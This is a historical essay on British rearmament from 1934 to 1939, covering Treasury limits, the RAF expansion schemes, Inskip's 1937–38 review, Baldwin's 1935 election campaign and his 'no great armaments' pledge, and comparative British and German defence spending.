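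Londonderry had his own department's interests in mind, and newspaper opinion was not the same as voters' opinion. Even so, he did not ask for more that year, explaining that the disarmament talks were still going on and that airfields, buildings and trained men would take years to provide.

By June newspapers were reporting on the choice between the services. The Timaru Herald's *More Money for Defence* (1934) reported that Britain could not afford to equal every other power in every arm, and that officials put the air force first. The army's main tasks would be home defence and supplying men for overseas garrisons. It also mentioned an alternative scheme to raise army spending from £39 million a year to almost the navy's £56 million, but ministers adopted nothing similar.

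An army for the Continent would have reminded voters of 1914–18, while ministers could present squadrons based in England as protection for people's homes. That probably made the army easier to refuse. It does not explain the smaller total, because the press was asking for more spending on the air force. Chamberlain would probably have preferred aircraft to an army even if no election had been due.

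Public opinion may have had more effect on the kind of air force that Britain built. Ministers chose a large front line with few reserves partly to deter Hitler and, according to Postan, partly to reassure people at home that the government was keeping its promises. The Air Ministry had not asked for a fully balanced force either, because much faster all-metal monoplanes were on the way and the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete. Money was therefore not the only limit on the RAF in 1934 and 1935.

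### The larger programme of 1935–36

When Baldwin announced a home force of 1,500 aircraft in May 1935, the government initially responded with an extra vote of £1 million. The Defence Requirements Committee reported again that July and in November, the month of the general election. Ministers considered the November report, which was much larger than the 1934 report, over the winter.

The navy's needs show why the cost rose so fast. By 1942, seven battleships, 24 cruisers and 83 destroyers would be well past replacement age, so the Admiralty had to spend heavily just to keep the fleet from shrinking. It also wanted a "two-power standard", a fleet that could defend British interests against Japan and fight Germany at the same time. Postan compares the two targets with the fleet of 1934.

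| Type | In service, 1934 | Committee's standard for 1942 | Two-power standard for 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Aircraft carriers | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Cruisers | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Destroyer flotillas | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| Submarines | 50 | 55 | 82 |

The Cabinet approved the committee's standard, spread over seven yearly building programmes. In 1936 it agreed to speed these up so that the navy would get as many ships as industry could build within three years. But it ruled out emergency measures over labour and any large diversion of the shipyards' ordinary work. The Treasury repeatedly refused the Admiralty's requests for the larger fleet.

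More money would not have produced warships quickly. The closure of the Beardmore works at Dalmuir, near Glasgow, in 1930 had roughly halved Britain's capacity to make the mountings for naval guns. By October 1932 the Admiralty was warning that the supply of mountings determined the pace of all naval construction.

The RAF's new plan, Scheme F, ended the policy of putting nearly everything in the front line. It provided for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years, compared with 3,800 over two years under the previous plan, and most of the increase went into reserves. The squadrons would also get modern types, including the Hurricane, the Spitfire and the Wellington. The Cabinet approved it in February 1936 and outlined the whole programme in the March Defence White Paper.

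The army again got less than it wanted. Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* notes that Chamberlain consistently opposed equipping the part-time Territorial divisions to reinforce the regular expeditionary force. Without these reinforcements, Britain could send a few divisions to France but could not replace their losses or add to them for many months.

### Rearming without disturbing trade

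Arms orders did not get priority in the factories even after the Cabinet had approved them, because the government's rule was that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. Ministers believed that if factories switched from ordinary goods to weapons, Britain would lose export customers and the economic recovery would stall. Later in 1936 the government postponed the completion of Scheme F by six months, and said openly that this was to protect industry from disruption.

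Postan points out that nobody had measured how much of the country's industry the services' programmes would absorb. Officials also ignored the many people still out of work. When a Chancellor told the services that industry could not deliver what they wanted in time, he assumed that the government would not reorganise industry to suit them, so the limit he described was partly the result of his own policy. The government began to reorganise industry in 1938 and 1939, when war seemed close.

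In the debate of November 1936, Churchill proposed a Ministry of Supply that would take over, step by step, the design and manufacture of everything for the army and the RAF. The Admiralty would keep warships, heavy guns, torpedoes and a few smaller items. An Act of Parliament would give the ministry peacetime powers over industry. It would also provide stronger powers, including control of profits, which the ministry could use in a national emergency if both Houses voted for them. Churchill told MPs that "some interference with the normal trade of the country would be inevitable", but that he had never proposed war conditions in peacetime.

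Churchill gave an example of what happened without such a ministry. A British company had received two orders for the same kind of large bearing, one from a French firm for gun lathes and the other from Germany for civilian rolling mills. It took the German order because it paid better. Some weeks later a director learned by chance that the French firm was making the lathes for Woolwich Arsenal. By then it was too late to do the work in England, so the company's American branch had to make the bearings. Nobody had broken a rule, because no official was responsible for telling companies which orders mattered to British defence.

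Inskip had argued two days earlier that the ministry would do more harm than good. According to Churchill's summary in Hansard, Inskip said it would delay existing programmes, destroy the export trade, upset the country's finances and turn Britain into "one vast munitions camp". Inskip had added that the decision was not final and that the government would review it within weeks. Churchill asked what ministers could learn in that time that would make it worth ruining the export trade.

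Sir Samuel Hoare, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, held a similar view to Inskip. The Liberal Graham White recalled him saying that a Minister of Supply without adequate powers would be worse than useless, while one with adequate powers would revolutionise industry and disrupt commerce. Baldwin, replying to Churchill, described this disagreement as the practical difference between them.

Peace opinion cannot explain why the government refused to set up a Ministry of Supply. White's party wanted the state to control arms manufacture, as a Royal Commission had just recommended, and he could not see how to do that without something like such a ministry. Attlee, the Labour leader, noted that France was already taking over its private arms makers. A government worried about Liberal and Labour voters could have presented the ministry as a way of controlling the arms trade, but this one was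 more concerned to leave business alone. It set up the ministry only in the summer of 1939, mainly for the army.

### The loan and the "fourth arm"

By 1937 the programme cost more than Chamberlain was willing to raise in taxes each year. In his last months as Chancellor, the government decided to borrow up to £400 million for defence over five years. This was a large concession from a Treasury that had blamed the crisis of 1931 on unbalanced budgets. According to Postan, the standard rate of income tax also rose, from 4s. 6d. in the pound in 1934 to 7s. 6d. in 1939.

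Treasury officials worried about Britain's reserves of gold and foreign currency as well as the budget deficit. Britain imported much of its food and raw materials and paid for them partly with exports. Rearmament increased imports of metals and machine tools and took engineering workers away from export industries, so Britain had to draw on its reserves to pay for imports. If employers also competed for scarce workers, wages and prices would rise, which would make British exports harder to sell and each weapon more expensive. From the spring of 1938, investors moved money out of London to safer places, which drained the reserves further.

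Peden argues that even John Maynard Keynes, whose *General Theory* (1936) made the case for public spending in a slump, saw the balance of payments as the central problem. Putting unemployed men to work building aircraft would not produce the foreign currency needed to pay for imported materials. Peden is responding to the claim, for which Keynes is sometimes cited, that the government could have spent more without difficulty.

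The Treasury defended limits on arms spending as sound strategy. Sir John Simon, who succeeded Chamberlain as Chancellor, called finance something like a "fourth arm" of defence, alongside the three services. He argued that Britain could not match Germany in a short war but might win a long one with its navy, empire and credit, and that it would lose its main advantage if it spent its reserves on weapons in peacetime. Inskip adopted the argument and added that financial stability was itself a deterrent, because Germany would fear a long war only if Britain looked able to pay for one.

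The weakness of this argument was that Britain could use its long-term strength only if it survived the first German attack. It would be much safer if France survived too, because Germany could otherwise use air and naval bases across the Channel. A long-war strategy therefore needed an ally that could hold out, but the Treasury most wanted to limit the army, the service that might have helped France.

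### Inskip's review, 1937–38

Just before he became prime minister, Chamberlain began comparing the whole defence programme with the country's resources. The services kept adding costly new demands to their plans, and the Treasury complained that it could not control spending if this continued. At the end of June 1937 the Cabinet asked Inskip to review the cost of rearmament and of maintaining the larger forces it would create.

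Four senior officials helped him, including Hankey and Edward Bridges, who ran the Treasury division that dealt with defence. The Chiefs of Staff usually reported together, but for this review each gave evidence about his own service. Peden says they were in effect bidding against one another.

Inskip's interim report of December 1937 gave first priority to protecting Britain from air attack and securing its trade routes, second to defending the empire, and last to helping allies defend their territory. The army would therefore lack the reserves of equipment and ammunition it needed to fight on the Continent when war began. The Cabinet accepted the report, although Inskip conceded that Britain might have to improvise an army if Germany threatened to overrun France, and that people would then blame the government for failing to prepare for so obvious a danger.

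The limits had some support among the service chiefs as well as in the Treasury. Sir Ernle Chatfield, the head of the navy and chairman of the Chiefs of Staff, told the review that Britain could not afford the army the War Office wanted as well as the navy and air force it needed. Two days later the chiefs predicted that Germany would probably lack the strength to attack the defended frontiers of France and Belgium until 1939 or 1940. Hankey suggested the order of priorities. Gibbs likewise concludes that under Chamberlain the chiefs and ministers held very similar views on grand strategy.

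The Cabinet wanted to keep defence spending for the five years from April 1937 to March 1942 within £1,500 million. Borrowing would cover £400 million, leaving about £1,100 million to come from taxes. The Cabinet asked the services to revise their plans to fit, but nearly all of them submitted higher figures. *Defence Expenditure in Future Years*, a secret report that Inskip, the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, wrote in February 1938, gives the forecasts.

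| Service | October 1937 | February 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, smaller fleet | 534.5 | 625.1 |
| Navy, larger fleet | 599.5 | 667.1 |
| Army | 467.4, plus roughly 100 for items not fully costed | 576.4 |
| RAF | 467.5 for the existing plan or 650.0 for Scheme J | 567.5 for Scheme K |

Interest, air-raid precautions and various extras brought the total to between £1,926 million and £1,968 million. The Admiralty attributed £53 million of its increase for the larger fleet to causes other than naval aircraft. Two-fifths of that £53 million came from higher wages and prices, which supported the Treasury's warning about inflation.

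The army's forecast shows that changing strategy saved little money. The War Office now assumed that its field force would defend Egypt against Italy rather than fight in France, so the force needed fewer tanks and less ammunition. But a desert campaign far from Britain needed more lorries and larger stocks of other supplies, so the net saving on the field force was only about £14 million. Better barracks, recruiting, amenities and civil protection then added £37 million.

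The Air Ministry, by contrast, made real cuts. Its Scheme K kept all the fighters requested in Scheme J but cut the bombers from 1,442 to 1,350 and the war reserves behind most of the force from 16 weeks to about nine. The ministry chose 1,350 because it expected Germany to have that many bombers by the summer of 1938, but Britain would not reach that number with full crews and reserves until 1941. In trying to fit the budget, the ministry had repeated a weakness of the 1934 programme by choosing a front line to match Germany's with too little behind it.

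Inskip's February report also discussed public opinion, but on taxes rather than peace. If spending went far above £1,500 million, the Treasury expected to cover the excess with higher taxes, not more borrowing. Inskip, the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, asked his colleagues to consider how such taxes would affect public confidence and "the attitude of the people of this country to the defence programmes". He seems to have assumed that people now accepted rearmament, and to have worried that they would turn against it if it cost them too much.

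The Cabinet settled close to the Treasury's limit. It fixed the navy's "ration" at £410 million over three years, almost exactly what the Admiralty had forecast for the smaller fleet in 1938–40. The larger fleet would have cost about £14 million more over those years. Inskip did allow the services to speed up their programmes if this did not disturb trade, and he recommended another review in a year.

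The War Office kept within the limit but did not follow Inskip's priorities, which put air defence first. It cut its anti-aircraft programme by more than it cut the expeditionary force. Lord Gort, the head of the army, persuaded ministers that new field guns were as urgent as anti-aircraft guns, because foreign artillery would outrange the old ones wherever the army fought. In a brief of March 1938 that Peden quotes, Bridges wrote that the War Office was still "clinging" to an army that could fight on the Continent.

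### How the limits gave way, 1938–39

Lord Swinton, the Air Secretary, asked the Cabinet in March 1938 to give arms orders some priority over civilian business. Germany annexed Austria that month, and the government relaxed its rule against disrupting normal trade. Simon still objected to the RAF's next plan. In Postan's paraphrase, he argued that Britain could not reach the proposed spending "unless Britain turned herself into a different kind of nation". He said Germany had got rid of its war debt and had poorer social services.

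Cutting social services to pay for aircraft would certainly have been unpopular, and Peden lists the assumption that no government would do it as one of the limits on what Britain could afford. By 1938, voters' expectations of social spending may have restrained rearmament more than any wish for disarmament did.

In April 1938 a committee of ministers under Chamberlain stopped basing the RAF's programme on a sum of money and asked manufacturers how many aircraft they could build if everything went well. The manufacturers estimated 12,000 in two years. The Cabinet approved that number as Scheme L on 27 April, which made industrial capacity the limit on the RAF's programme.

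Production soon fell behind. Scheme F had delivered only 4,500 of its 8,000 aircraft in two years, and some 3,000 of those came from earlier orders for older types. The Spitfire was not yet in production when Scheme L replaced Scheme F. Machine tools and buildings ran short in places, but Swinton had helped firms to build new factories from 1936, and by 1938 the industry had more floor space than it could use. The main shortage was skilled labour, although more than a million and a half people were unemployed at the end of 1937.

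Labour had raised this problem two years before. On 10 March 1936 the party's opening speaker asked which trades were short of workers and how the government meant to find them (Hansard, 1936). He reminded ministers that many craftsmen had lost their work after the First World War and emigrated, and that the unions had given up hard-won protections during it. Three disputes had already broken out in the aircraft industry. He complained that the government had been talking to the employers' federation for months without consulting the Trades Union Congress. Simon, replying for the government, agreed that these difficulties were real but said they could be dealt with later and were no reason to reject the plan.

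In the first months of Scheme L, aircraft firms took on workers far more slowly than they had promised, and output stayed near 200 aircraft a month. The Air Ministry brought in Ernest Lemon, a railway engineer, to plan production. By September 1938 he had calculated that to finish the scheme on time, the industry would have to grow from just over 60,000 workers to more than 180,000 by January. It would need to add 30,000 workers a month, half its September workforce, when firms could absorb no more than eight per cent.

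Workers could not be compelled to transfer in peacetime, so Lemon's solution was to take the work to them by having the main aircraft firms pass at least 35 per cent of their outstanding orders to other engineering companies. Until then the Air Staff had accepted the view that aircraft were too complicated for firms without experience of building them. In the first half of 1939 the industry delivered 3,483 aircraft against a programme of 3,155. The success of subcontracting suggests that the way the Air Ministry had organised the work, as well as a lack of trained people, contributed to the earlier shortage.

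The other services waited longer. The navy got an extra £10.5 million for small ships in August 1938, but its spending was still rationed. The army's role changed only after the Munich agreement, when France, having lost the support of the Czechoslovak army, demanded a greater British effort on land. On 22 February 1939 Chamberlain reluctantly agreed to equip the regular expeditionary force for war on the Continent, with the first two divisions ready to sail within 21 days of mobilisation. Five weeks later he decided to double the Territorial Army from 13 divisions to 26.

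That spring the government also doubled the limit on defence borrowing to £800 million. The strain the Treasury had predicted was now appearing, and by the summer ministers were considering near-wartime controls on private investment.

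## How rearmament was put to voters in 1935

Ministers who doubted that voters would accept rearmament still had to explain it to them, because defence spending was due to rise by about £10 million in 1935–36 and a general election was coming. In March 1935 the government gave German rearmament as a leading reason for rearming, but in the autumn campaign it relied much more on the League of Nations.

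### The White Paper of March 1935

The first Defence White Paper, initialled by MacDonald, came out at the beginning of March. In it the government reviewed its efforts for peace and disarmament and concluded that once a country had resorted to force, the existing international machinery "cannot be relied upon as a protection against an aggressor". The government named Germany as rearming in breach of the Versailles treaty and teaching its young people to think in terms of war.

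The proposals were small. According to Hansard (1935), Baldwin told the Commons on 11 March that ministers wanted "no increase in the Army, no increase in the Navy", and an air force at least equal to the nearest one that could strike at Britain. Parliament had already debated RAF expansion the previous summer. The new money would mostly go to ammunition, coast and anti-aircraft defences, and better equipment for existing forces. Baldwin called "rearmament" a misleading word for these plans.

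Baldwin spent much of the speech showing that other countries had armed first. He said British governments had spent £66 million less on defence since 1925 than if they had kept to that year's level. The Royal Navy had shrunk from 102,000 men to 89,000 in about six years, while the Russian army had grown from 600,000 to 940,000 in four. He presented the White Paper as a democratic government's attempt to tell "what it believes to be the truth to democracy". He also said that one of the greatest perils democracies faced was leaders without the courage to do so, though he did not fully meet that standard in his own election campaign eight months later.

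Clement Attlee, Labour's deputy leader, moved a vote of censure. He did not deny that Germany was rearming, and said his party detested German militarism. He objected that a country cannot know how much defence it needs until it has chosen a foreign policy. Under collective security it needs only enough to stop an aggressor with the help of others. In an alliance it must weigh its side's forces against the other side's, and if it stands alone it must be ready for any attacker. Attlee could not tell which of these the government was preparing for. He also used Baldwin's warning about bombers against him, telling ministers they were deceiving the country if they claimed anti-aircraft guns would protect it.

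Samuel, for the Liberals, noticed that ministers hoped to win the peace movement's support for more arms by appealing to Britain's obligations under the League and the Locarno Treaty. He called this argument "specious" and "hypocritical". If Britain needed a powerful air force to do its duty under Locarno, he reasoned, then so did Germany, which had signed the same treaty, and each new bomber on either side would count as a service to peace. He thought the only argument for the increases that deserved serious attention was that countries outside the League were arming fast and might endanger Britain.

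Both men complained about the timing, because Simon had been about to leave for talks in Berlin. Hitler had put off the visit, saying he had a cold, and MPs laughed when Baldwin said he hoped Hitler would soon recover his normal strength.

The government easily defeated Attlee's motion, by 424 votes to 79 according to *Censure Motion Defeated*, a cable printed in New Zealand. The House then voted by 412 to 78 for an amendment by Sir Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary and Neville's half-brother. The amendment approved the government's policy as necessary for national defence and for "the discharge of our international obligations". The *News Chronicle*, a Liberal paper, called Baldwin's defence of the White Paper at best a half-truth. The Spectator (1935) was dissatisfied with the debate but thought that Baldwin and Austen Chamberlain had convinced most of the House that the increases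 were unavoidable. In the same issue, its parliamentary correspondent wrote that Samuel's speech had misfired and that government supporters had shown no jingoism or pleasure in the larger estimates.

Five days after the debate, Hitler announced conscription, in open breach of the Versailles treaty. After that, the White Paper's passage on Germany was much harder to dismiss, and ministers could have made it the basis of their election campaign.

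### Chamberlain and Baldwin before the election

By the autumn Baldwin was prime minister and Italy had invaded Abyssinia. Neville Chamberlain wanted rearmament to dominate the election and clearly divide the government from Labour. Baldwin preferred to present it as necessary to meet Britain's international obligations. Williamson, who draws on Maurice Cowling's *The Impact of Hitler*, stresses that the two men disagreed about presentation, not policy. Chamberlain had cut the 1934 programme as Chancellor, so it is a little odd that he was the bolder campaigner, but being more open about rearmament did not commit him to spending more on it.

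Baldwin won the argument. Giles (1976), in *An Analysis of the Parliamentary Opposition to the National Government's Handling of the International Situation*, reports that Baldwin apparently took the advice of party agents and officials. Conservative candidates often mentioned rearmament, but the party played it down as the campaign went on. Tom Jones, a former deputy secretary to the Cabinet and a close friend of Baldwin, wrote that Baldwin had proclaimed the need for more arms "only very slowly, and with obvious reluctance", and had avoided Churchill's enthusiasm for ships and guns.

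The Abyssinian crisis made Baldwin's approach much easier. The government was now backing League sanctions against Italy, and the Peace Ballot had just shown how many people would declare support for the League. In mid-October the *Daily Herald*, Labour's newspaper, admitted that the gulf between the parties on foreign policy, apparently unbridgeable six months before, had gone. Giles quotes the historian C. L. Mowat's remark that the Conservatives had stolen the opposition's clothes.

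Baldwin explained the connection between the League and arms in a radio talk from Chequers, the first of twelve party broadcasts. According to a summary in the United Press Association's *British Elections*, he said the severest sanctions would inevitably lead to a blockade of Italy. The Royal Navy would take the brunt of any fighting that followed, "possibly alone if we are unfortunate", yet it had only three capital ships built since the war. Anyone who wanted the League to stop Mussolini therefore had a reason to want a modern British navy.

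Baldwin's argument was a good one for warships, but it had little to do with the air force, which was growing fastest. The government's advisers were mainly worried about Germany and Japan, rather than Italy, and had been planning against them since early 1934. The reason Baldwin gave voters for rearming was true, but it was not the main one.

### What the government promised

The three coalition leaders, Baldwin, MacDonald and Simon, signed a joint manifesto, *A Call to the Nation*. According to a Bodleian Library catalogue entry, the Conservatives did not issue their own. The leaders said the League would remain the "keystone" of British foreign policy and that they would keep trying to limit armaments by agreement.

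In its 1935 election manifesto, the National Government wrote that "the actual condition of our defence forces is not satisfactory" and that over the next few years it would have to repair gaps that had built up over a decade. It promised that the programme would go no further than the safety of Britain and the Empire and the country's obligations to the League required. The government itself would decide what safety required, so this limit was not as firm as it sounded.

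Most of the manifesto was about home affairs. The government claimed credit for a million new houses in four years and promised wider pensions and a school leaving age of 15.

Baldwin was blunter at the start of the campaign than later. According to Williamson, he said he would not stay in office unless he obtained the power to strengthen all the armed forces. This went further than his position at the time of the March White Paper, when he had not wanted a larger army or navy.

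On 31 October Baldwin spoke to the Peace Society. The United Press Association reported him as saying, "I give you my word that there will not be any great armaments programme." Its correspondent thought the promise was largely a reply to Labour, which had seized on the arms programme as its strongest issue. Government canvassers in industrial areas were encountering a widespread rumour that a vote for Baldwin would soon bring war.

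Baldwin repeated the promise in cinemas, but there he also argued for rearmament. In *The Prime Minister*, a newsreel appeal, he talked first about the trade revival, then about housing and health, and only then about defence. He said British influence would weaken "unless we make good the gaps in our defences". He would "never stand for a policy of great armaments", he said, but the country must have enough arms to be safe and to do its duty.

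Cinema audiences heard Baldwin ask for more arms and promise to limit them, in an appeal that did not mention Germany. The promise is better known than the request, partly because Churchill read it back to Baldwin in November 1936.

Churchill told a noisy meeting in Camberwell, south London, that Germany was spending £800 million a year on preparations for war and that Britain would be mad to leave its defences as they were. Neville Chamberlain, who had wanted an election about arms, gave a radio talk on 2 November. The United Press Association reported that he announced £100 million for roads over five years, predicted lower unemployment and defended sanctions. The sum for roads was twice what the Cabinet had allowed in 1934 to correct the worst defects in the forces.

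### The opposition campaign

Labour's manifesto accused the government of wanting a "vast and expensive rearmament". According to the United Press Association's *Critical Labour*, it also blamed ministers for failing to check Japan, wrecking the Disarmament Conference and exploiting an international crisis to win votes. Labour promised to maintain the forces Britain needed as a member of the League, and to propose that all countries abolish their national air forces.

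Labour's leaders were harsher in their speeches. Giles records that Attlee ridiculed the need for a "tremendous and costly" programme. Arthur Greenwood, another senior Labour politician, called Chamberlain "the merest scaremonger". Herbert Morrison, Labour's leader in London, said that Chamberlain would spend money on the means of death but not on the means of life. A. L. Rowse, a Labour candidate in Cornwall, told voters in 1935 that Britain was already "perfectly well equipped for all defensive purposes". He later wrote some of the fiercest attacks on Baldwin for failing to rearm.

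Greenwood's charge is the campaign's clearest example of a politician being accused of alarmism for giving a warning. Greenwood aimed it at the minister who had argued for speaking plainly, which suggests that Baldwin was right to expect such attacks, whatever their effect on the vote.

Labour's position was less simple than these speeches imply. The party wanted all-round disarmament but efficient forces in the meantime, according to *Menace of War*, a newspaper report of a Labour campaign speech. In his cinema appeal, Attlee spoke about unemployment, hours of work and low wages and did not mention arms, according to the shot list *Baldwin's Speech* (1935), which also covers the other party leaders. Lloyd George used his few minutes to ask for a halt to the increase in armaments.

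The Liberals under Samuel argued in their manifesto, quoted in *No Time for Election*, that this was the wrong time for an election. They said that all parties supported the government's actions at Geneva, and that Britain could not settle its future arms policy until it knew whether the League would succeed against Italy. They wrote that the nation ought not to be asked now for "a mandate on these matters for the next five years". In a speech reported in *Empire Defence*, Samuel called general disarmament the only real road to security. According to the Evening Post's *Against Re-Armament* (1935), the Independent Labour Party, a small socialist group that had broken with Labour, declared "relentless opposition" to rearmament because it would mean sacrificing hopes of social improvement.

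Voters who thought Baldwin was asking for too many weapons could choose among several parties. No party offered to rearm faster, though voters who wanted that could support a Conservative such as Churchill. Baldwin could therefore lose votes by sounding too warlike but had little reason to fear sounding too mild. That gave him a strong incentive to understate the programme, even if most voters would have accepted a larger one.

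### The result

In the election on 14 November, the government lost fewer than a hundred seats and kept a very large majority, according to Giles's figures.

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Conservative | 387 |
| Liberal National | 33 |
| National Labour | 8 |
| National | 3 |
| **Government total** | **431** |
| Labour | 154 |
| Liberal (Samuel's party and Lloyd George's group) | 21 |
| Independent Labour Party | 4 |
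| Communist | 1 |
| Independent | 4 |

The government won 53.6 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, an overall majority of 247. Labour gained a net 94 seats but was still far from power. Samuel, who had predicted in March that peace-minded voters would not be taken in by the government's argument, lost his own seat. The Conservatives also won back East Fulham.

The government could have lost another 120 seats and still had a majority. Baldwin did not know that when he spoke to the Peace Society, but he was not expecting a close result. At the start of the campaign, the *Daily Express* reported that competent observers predicted a majority of at least 140. The government would probably have lost some seats if it had campaigned more plainly for rearmament, but it is hard to believe that it would have lost its majority.

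The result was not clearly a verdict on arms. Giles argues that historians have made too much of foreign affairs in this election. Labour gave 14 of the 16 pages of its main pamphlet against the government to domestic matters, and the *Times* election handbook reported general agreement that the international situation had "played a very small part". Voters had little to decide on the League. The League of Nations Union gathered information from 567 constituencies and found that 550 of the new MPs had supported keeping up collective pressure on Italy. Rearmament did divide the parties, and Giles thinks the government could have made that division much sharper if it had wanted to.

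### Did Baldwin ask for a mandate?

Baldwin sought a mandate for rearmament in 1935. He asked for stronger forces in the manifesto, on the radio and in the cinema, and made them a condition of staying in office. His opponents understood the request and campaigned against it, and the Liberals objected specifically to his asking for a mandate. These facts contradict both the claim that he sought no mandate and Rust's later accusation that he had "deliberately concealed" his policy.

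The case that Baldwin understated the scale of rearmament is much stronger, although officials had not finished their plans when he gave his word to the Peace Society. The Defence Requirements Committee had reported in July but was still working on its much larger November report. In his opening broadcast, Baldwin warned that the opposition would exaggerate the size and cost of the programme, and said that any figure would be guesswork because the question was "still being examined". This was true, so he was not hiding a total that the Cabinet had already approved.

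But if Baldwin did not know how big the programme would be, he was in no position to promise that it would not be great. Everything ministers did know suggested that armaments would increase. In May they had announced that the home air force would grow to 1,500 first-line aircraft. In March Baldwin had told the Commons that many of the navy's battleships would be at least 30 years old by 1941, and that replacing them was becoming urgent.

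The second Defence White Paper appeared less than four months after the election. Time listed two new capital ships, an aircraft carrier, five cruisers, 6,000 more men for the navy and four new battalions of infantry. The Cabinet had also just approved more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years. Some of the ships were replacements, and none of this was beyond what the country needed for its safety, so Baldwin could say he had kept to the manifesto. But few in his Peace Society audience can have expected the programme, and Labour's phrase "vast and expensive" described it better than his promise did.

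Baldwin promised no "great armaments" to calm people who feared a large programme, and he did not explain that they might get one anyway. His defenders can reply that many of his listeners associated the phrase with the arms race before 1914, and that he may have been promising only that Britain would not start another. He said in his broadcast that he did not want huge forces.

Baldwin does not seem to have sought his mandate for rearmament quite openly. He was vague about its scale, and he changed the main reason he gave for it. In March the government had named Germany, and Samuel had told ministers that the danger from countries outside the League was the only argument he could take seriously. In the autumn Baldwin based his appeal on the League, the argument Samuel had called hypocritical. In a letter to government candidates, he described the election as a choice in which the National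 Government stood for united action in defence of the League and world peace.

The government's mandate therefore rested partly on a policy it soon damaged. In December newspapers revealed that Hoare, the Foreign Secretary, had agreed with the French prime minister on a plan to give Italy large parts of Abyssinia. The public reaction forced Hoare to resign. People who had voted for a stronger navy to serve the League had good reason to feel cheated, although German rearmament remained the stronger reason for building up the forces.

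Baldwin had talked about German air power in Parliament in November 1934 and again in May 1935, and newspapers had reported it widely, so a voter who followed politics could work out what the arms were for. The best of the three descriptions is that he asked for a mandate to rearm and got it, but understated how much rearmament it would cover. He came close to admitting this in 1936, when he told the Commons that he might have been less successful "by advocating certain courses".

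### Labour's change of position

Labour took nearly two years after the election to accept national rearmament. Williamson says the party opposed all rearmament until October 1935. That month its conference at Brighton voted heavily for sanctions against Italy. Lansbury, a pacifist, could not support them and resigned as leader, and Attlee succeeded him. Sir Stafford Cripps, the leading figure on Labour's left, also opposed sanctions, because he thought a war under the existing government would serve only imperial interests. Giles thinks Baldwin had watched these divisions and realised it was a good time for an election.

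Labour's new policy was to accept the use of force on behalf of the League but oppose any British military build-up outside a League system. This was coherent in principle, but any forces Britain contributed to the League would have to come from the army, navy and air force that Labour refused to enlarge.

German troops entered the Rhineland two days before the Commons began debating the second White Paper in March 1936. Asking the House to approve it, Baldwin again began with foreign policy before turning to arms, and Labour moved an amendment declaring that the country's safety "cannot be secured by reliance on armaments" (Hansard, 1936).

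That autumn Labour's conference spent a whole day on rearmament. *Labour and Rearmament* (Campbell, 1936) described the outcome as a compromise "open to the most diverse interpretations". Campbell was a Communist who wanted Labour to oppose the government's programme, so he had a reason to make the party look confused, but Labour's MPs did keep voting against the service estimates until July 1937. By then the government had published a third White Paper with a still larger programme.

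In 1935 voters could choose between a government that would rearm by an unspecified amount and a Labour Party that wanted to stop aggressors through the League but opposed a larger arms programme for Britain. Both parties moved towards more arms after the election. Baldwin had told voters he would rearm, but people who voted Labour to oppose rearmament saw the party drop its opposition within two years. Labour still opposed some defence measures after that, including conscription in May 1939.

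## How much time was lost, and to what

British officials named Germany as the main long-term danger in February 1934, and the Cabinet adopted a full rearmament programme two years later. Ministers waited another two years before they gave arms orders any priority over ordinary trade. They did not agree to equip an army for the Continent until February 1939. Fear of the voters helps to explain the two years before the programme, but very little of the two years after it, when ministers worried more about money and trade.

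### What Britain and Germany spent

The totals in the table come from *Interwar*, a chapter in a history of the British and Commonwealth armies. The German shares are those totals divided by the estimates of gross national product in *Populo Spring 2019* (2019).

| Year | Britain, £ million | Britain, % of GDP | Germany, million Reichsmarks | Germany, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 103.0 | 2.8 | 720 | no figure |
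| 1933 | 107.9 | 2.8 | 750 | 1.3 |
| 1934 | 113.9 | 2.8 | 4,093 | 6.1 |
| 1935 | 136.9 | about 3.3 | 5,492 | 7.4 |
| 1936 | 186.1 | about 4.2 | 10,271 | 12.4 |
| 1937 | 262.1 | 5.6 | 10,963 | 11.8 |
| 1938 | 382.5 | 7.7 | 17,247 | 16.4 |
| 1939 | 719.0 | no figure | 38,000 | 29.2 |

British years are financial years that begin in April, and the 1939 figures for both countries include the first months of the war. The British share for 1938 is from Engelsberg Ideas, and those for 1935 and 1936 are rough calculations from quarterly spending and output. The British totals cover all spending by the defence departments, including pay and upkeep. Weapons and warlike stores made up only about a fifth of the total in 1932–33, by Postan's figures.

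Other series give different figures. Chatham House puts British defence spending at 2.5 per cent of national product in 1935 and 3.8 per cent in 1937. *Populo Spring 2019* gives higher German spending than the table for 1933, at 1,900 million Reichsmarks, and lower for 1939, at 30,000 million. The German figure for 1933 is the least certain in the table, because Germany was hiding its early rearmament.

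*Interwar* reports that after 1933 Britain multiplied its defence spending by 24 and Germany by 75. Those multiples run to 1940, when both countries were at war. Between 1933 and 1938, British spending rose by a factor of about 3.5 and German spending by a factor of 23. Most of that difference came from the single year between 1933 and 1934, when German spending rose more than fivefold, or about twofold if the higher figure for 1933 is right. From 1934 to 1938, German spending rose by a factor of 4.2 and British spending by a factor of 3.4.

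Germany therefore gained its lead at the start. *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment* (Fremdling and Staeglin, 2016) reaches the same conclusion from a study of German industry and employment. It finds that rearmament had gathered momentum as early as 1934, and corrects Overy, who had dated its growing importance from 1936. In the summer of 1934, just after German spending had risen sharply, British ministers were cutting back their first programme.

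### Measuring the delay

Baldwin told the Commons in 1936 that a democracy is always two years behind a dictator. Britain was further behind in the share of national income it spent on defence, which did not reach Germany's 1934 level until 1938. But that comparison probably overstates the delay, because Britain already had a powerful navy, was surrounded by sea and had France as a likely ally, so it did not need to match Germany's effort.

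*Interwar* quotes a more modest estimate from the Cabinet Secretary, who in December 1938 thought there was little wrong with the scale of Britain's preparations but added, "I wish we had started rearming a year earlier."

If Britain had spent each year from April 1934 what it actually spent a year later, the services would have had an extra £269 million by March 1938, six months before Munich. That is slightly more than they spent in all of 1937–38. Factories and shipyards could not have turned all of it into weapons, so the loss in equipment was smaller than the loss in money.

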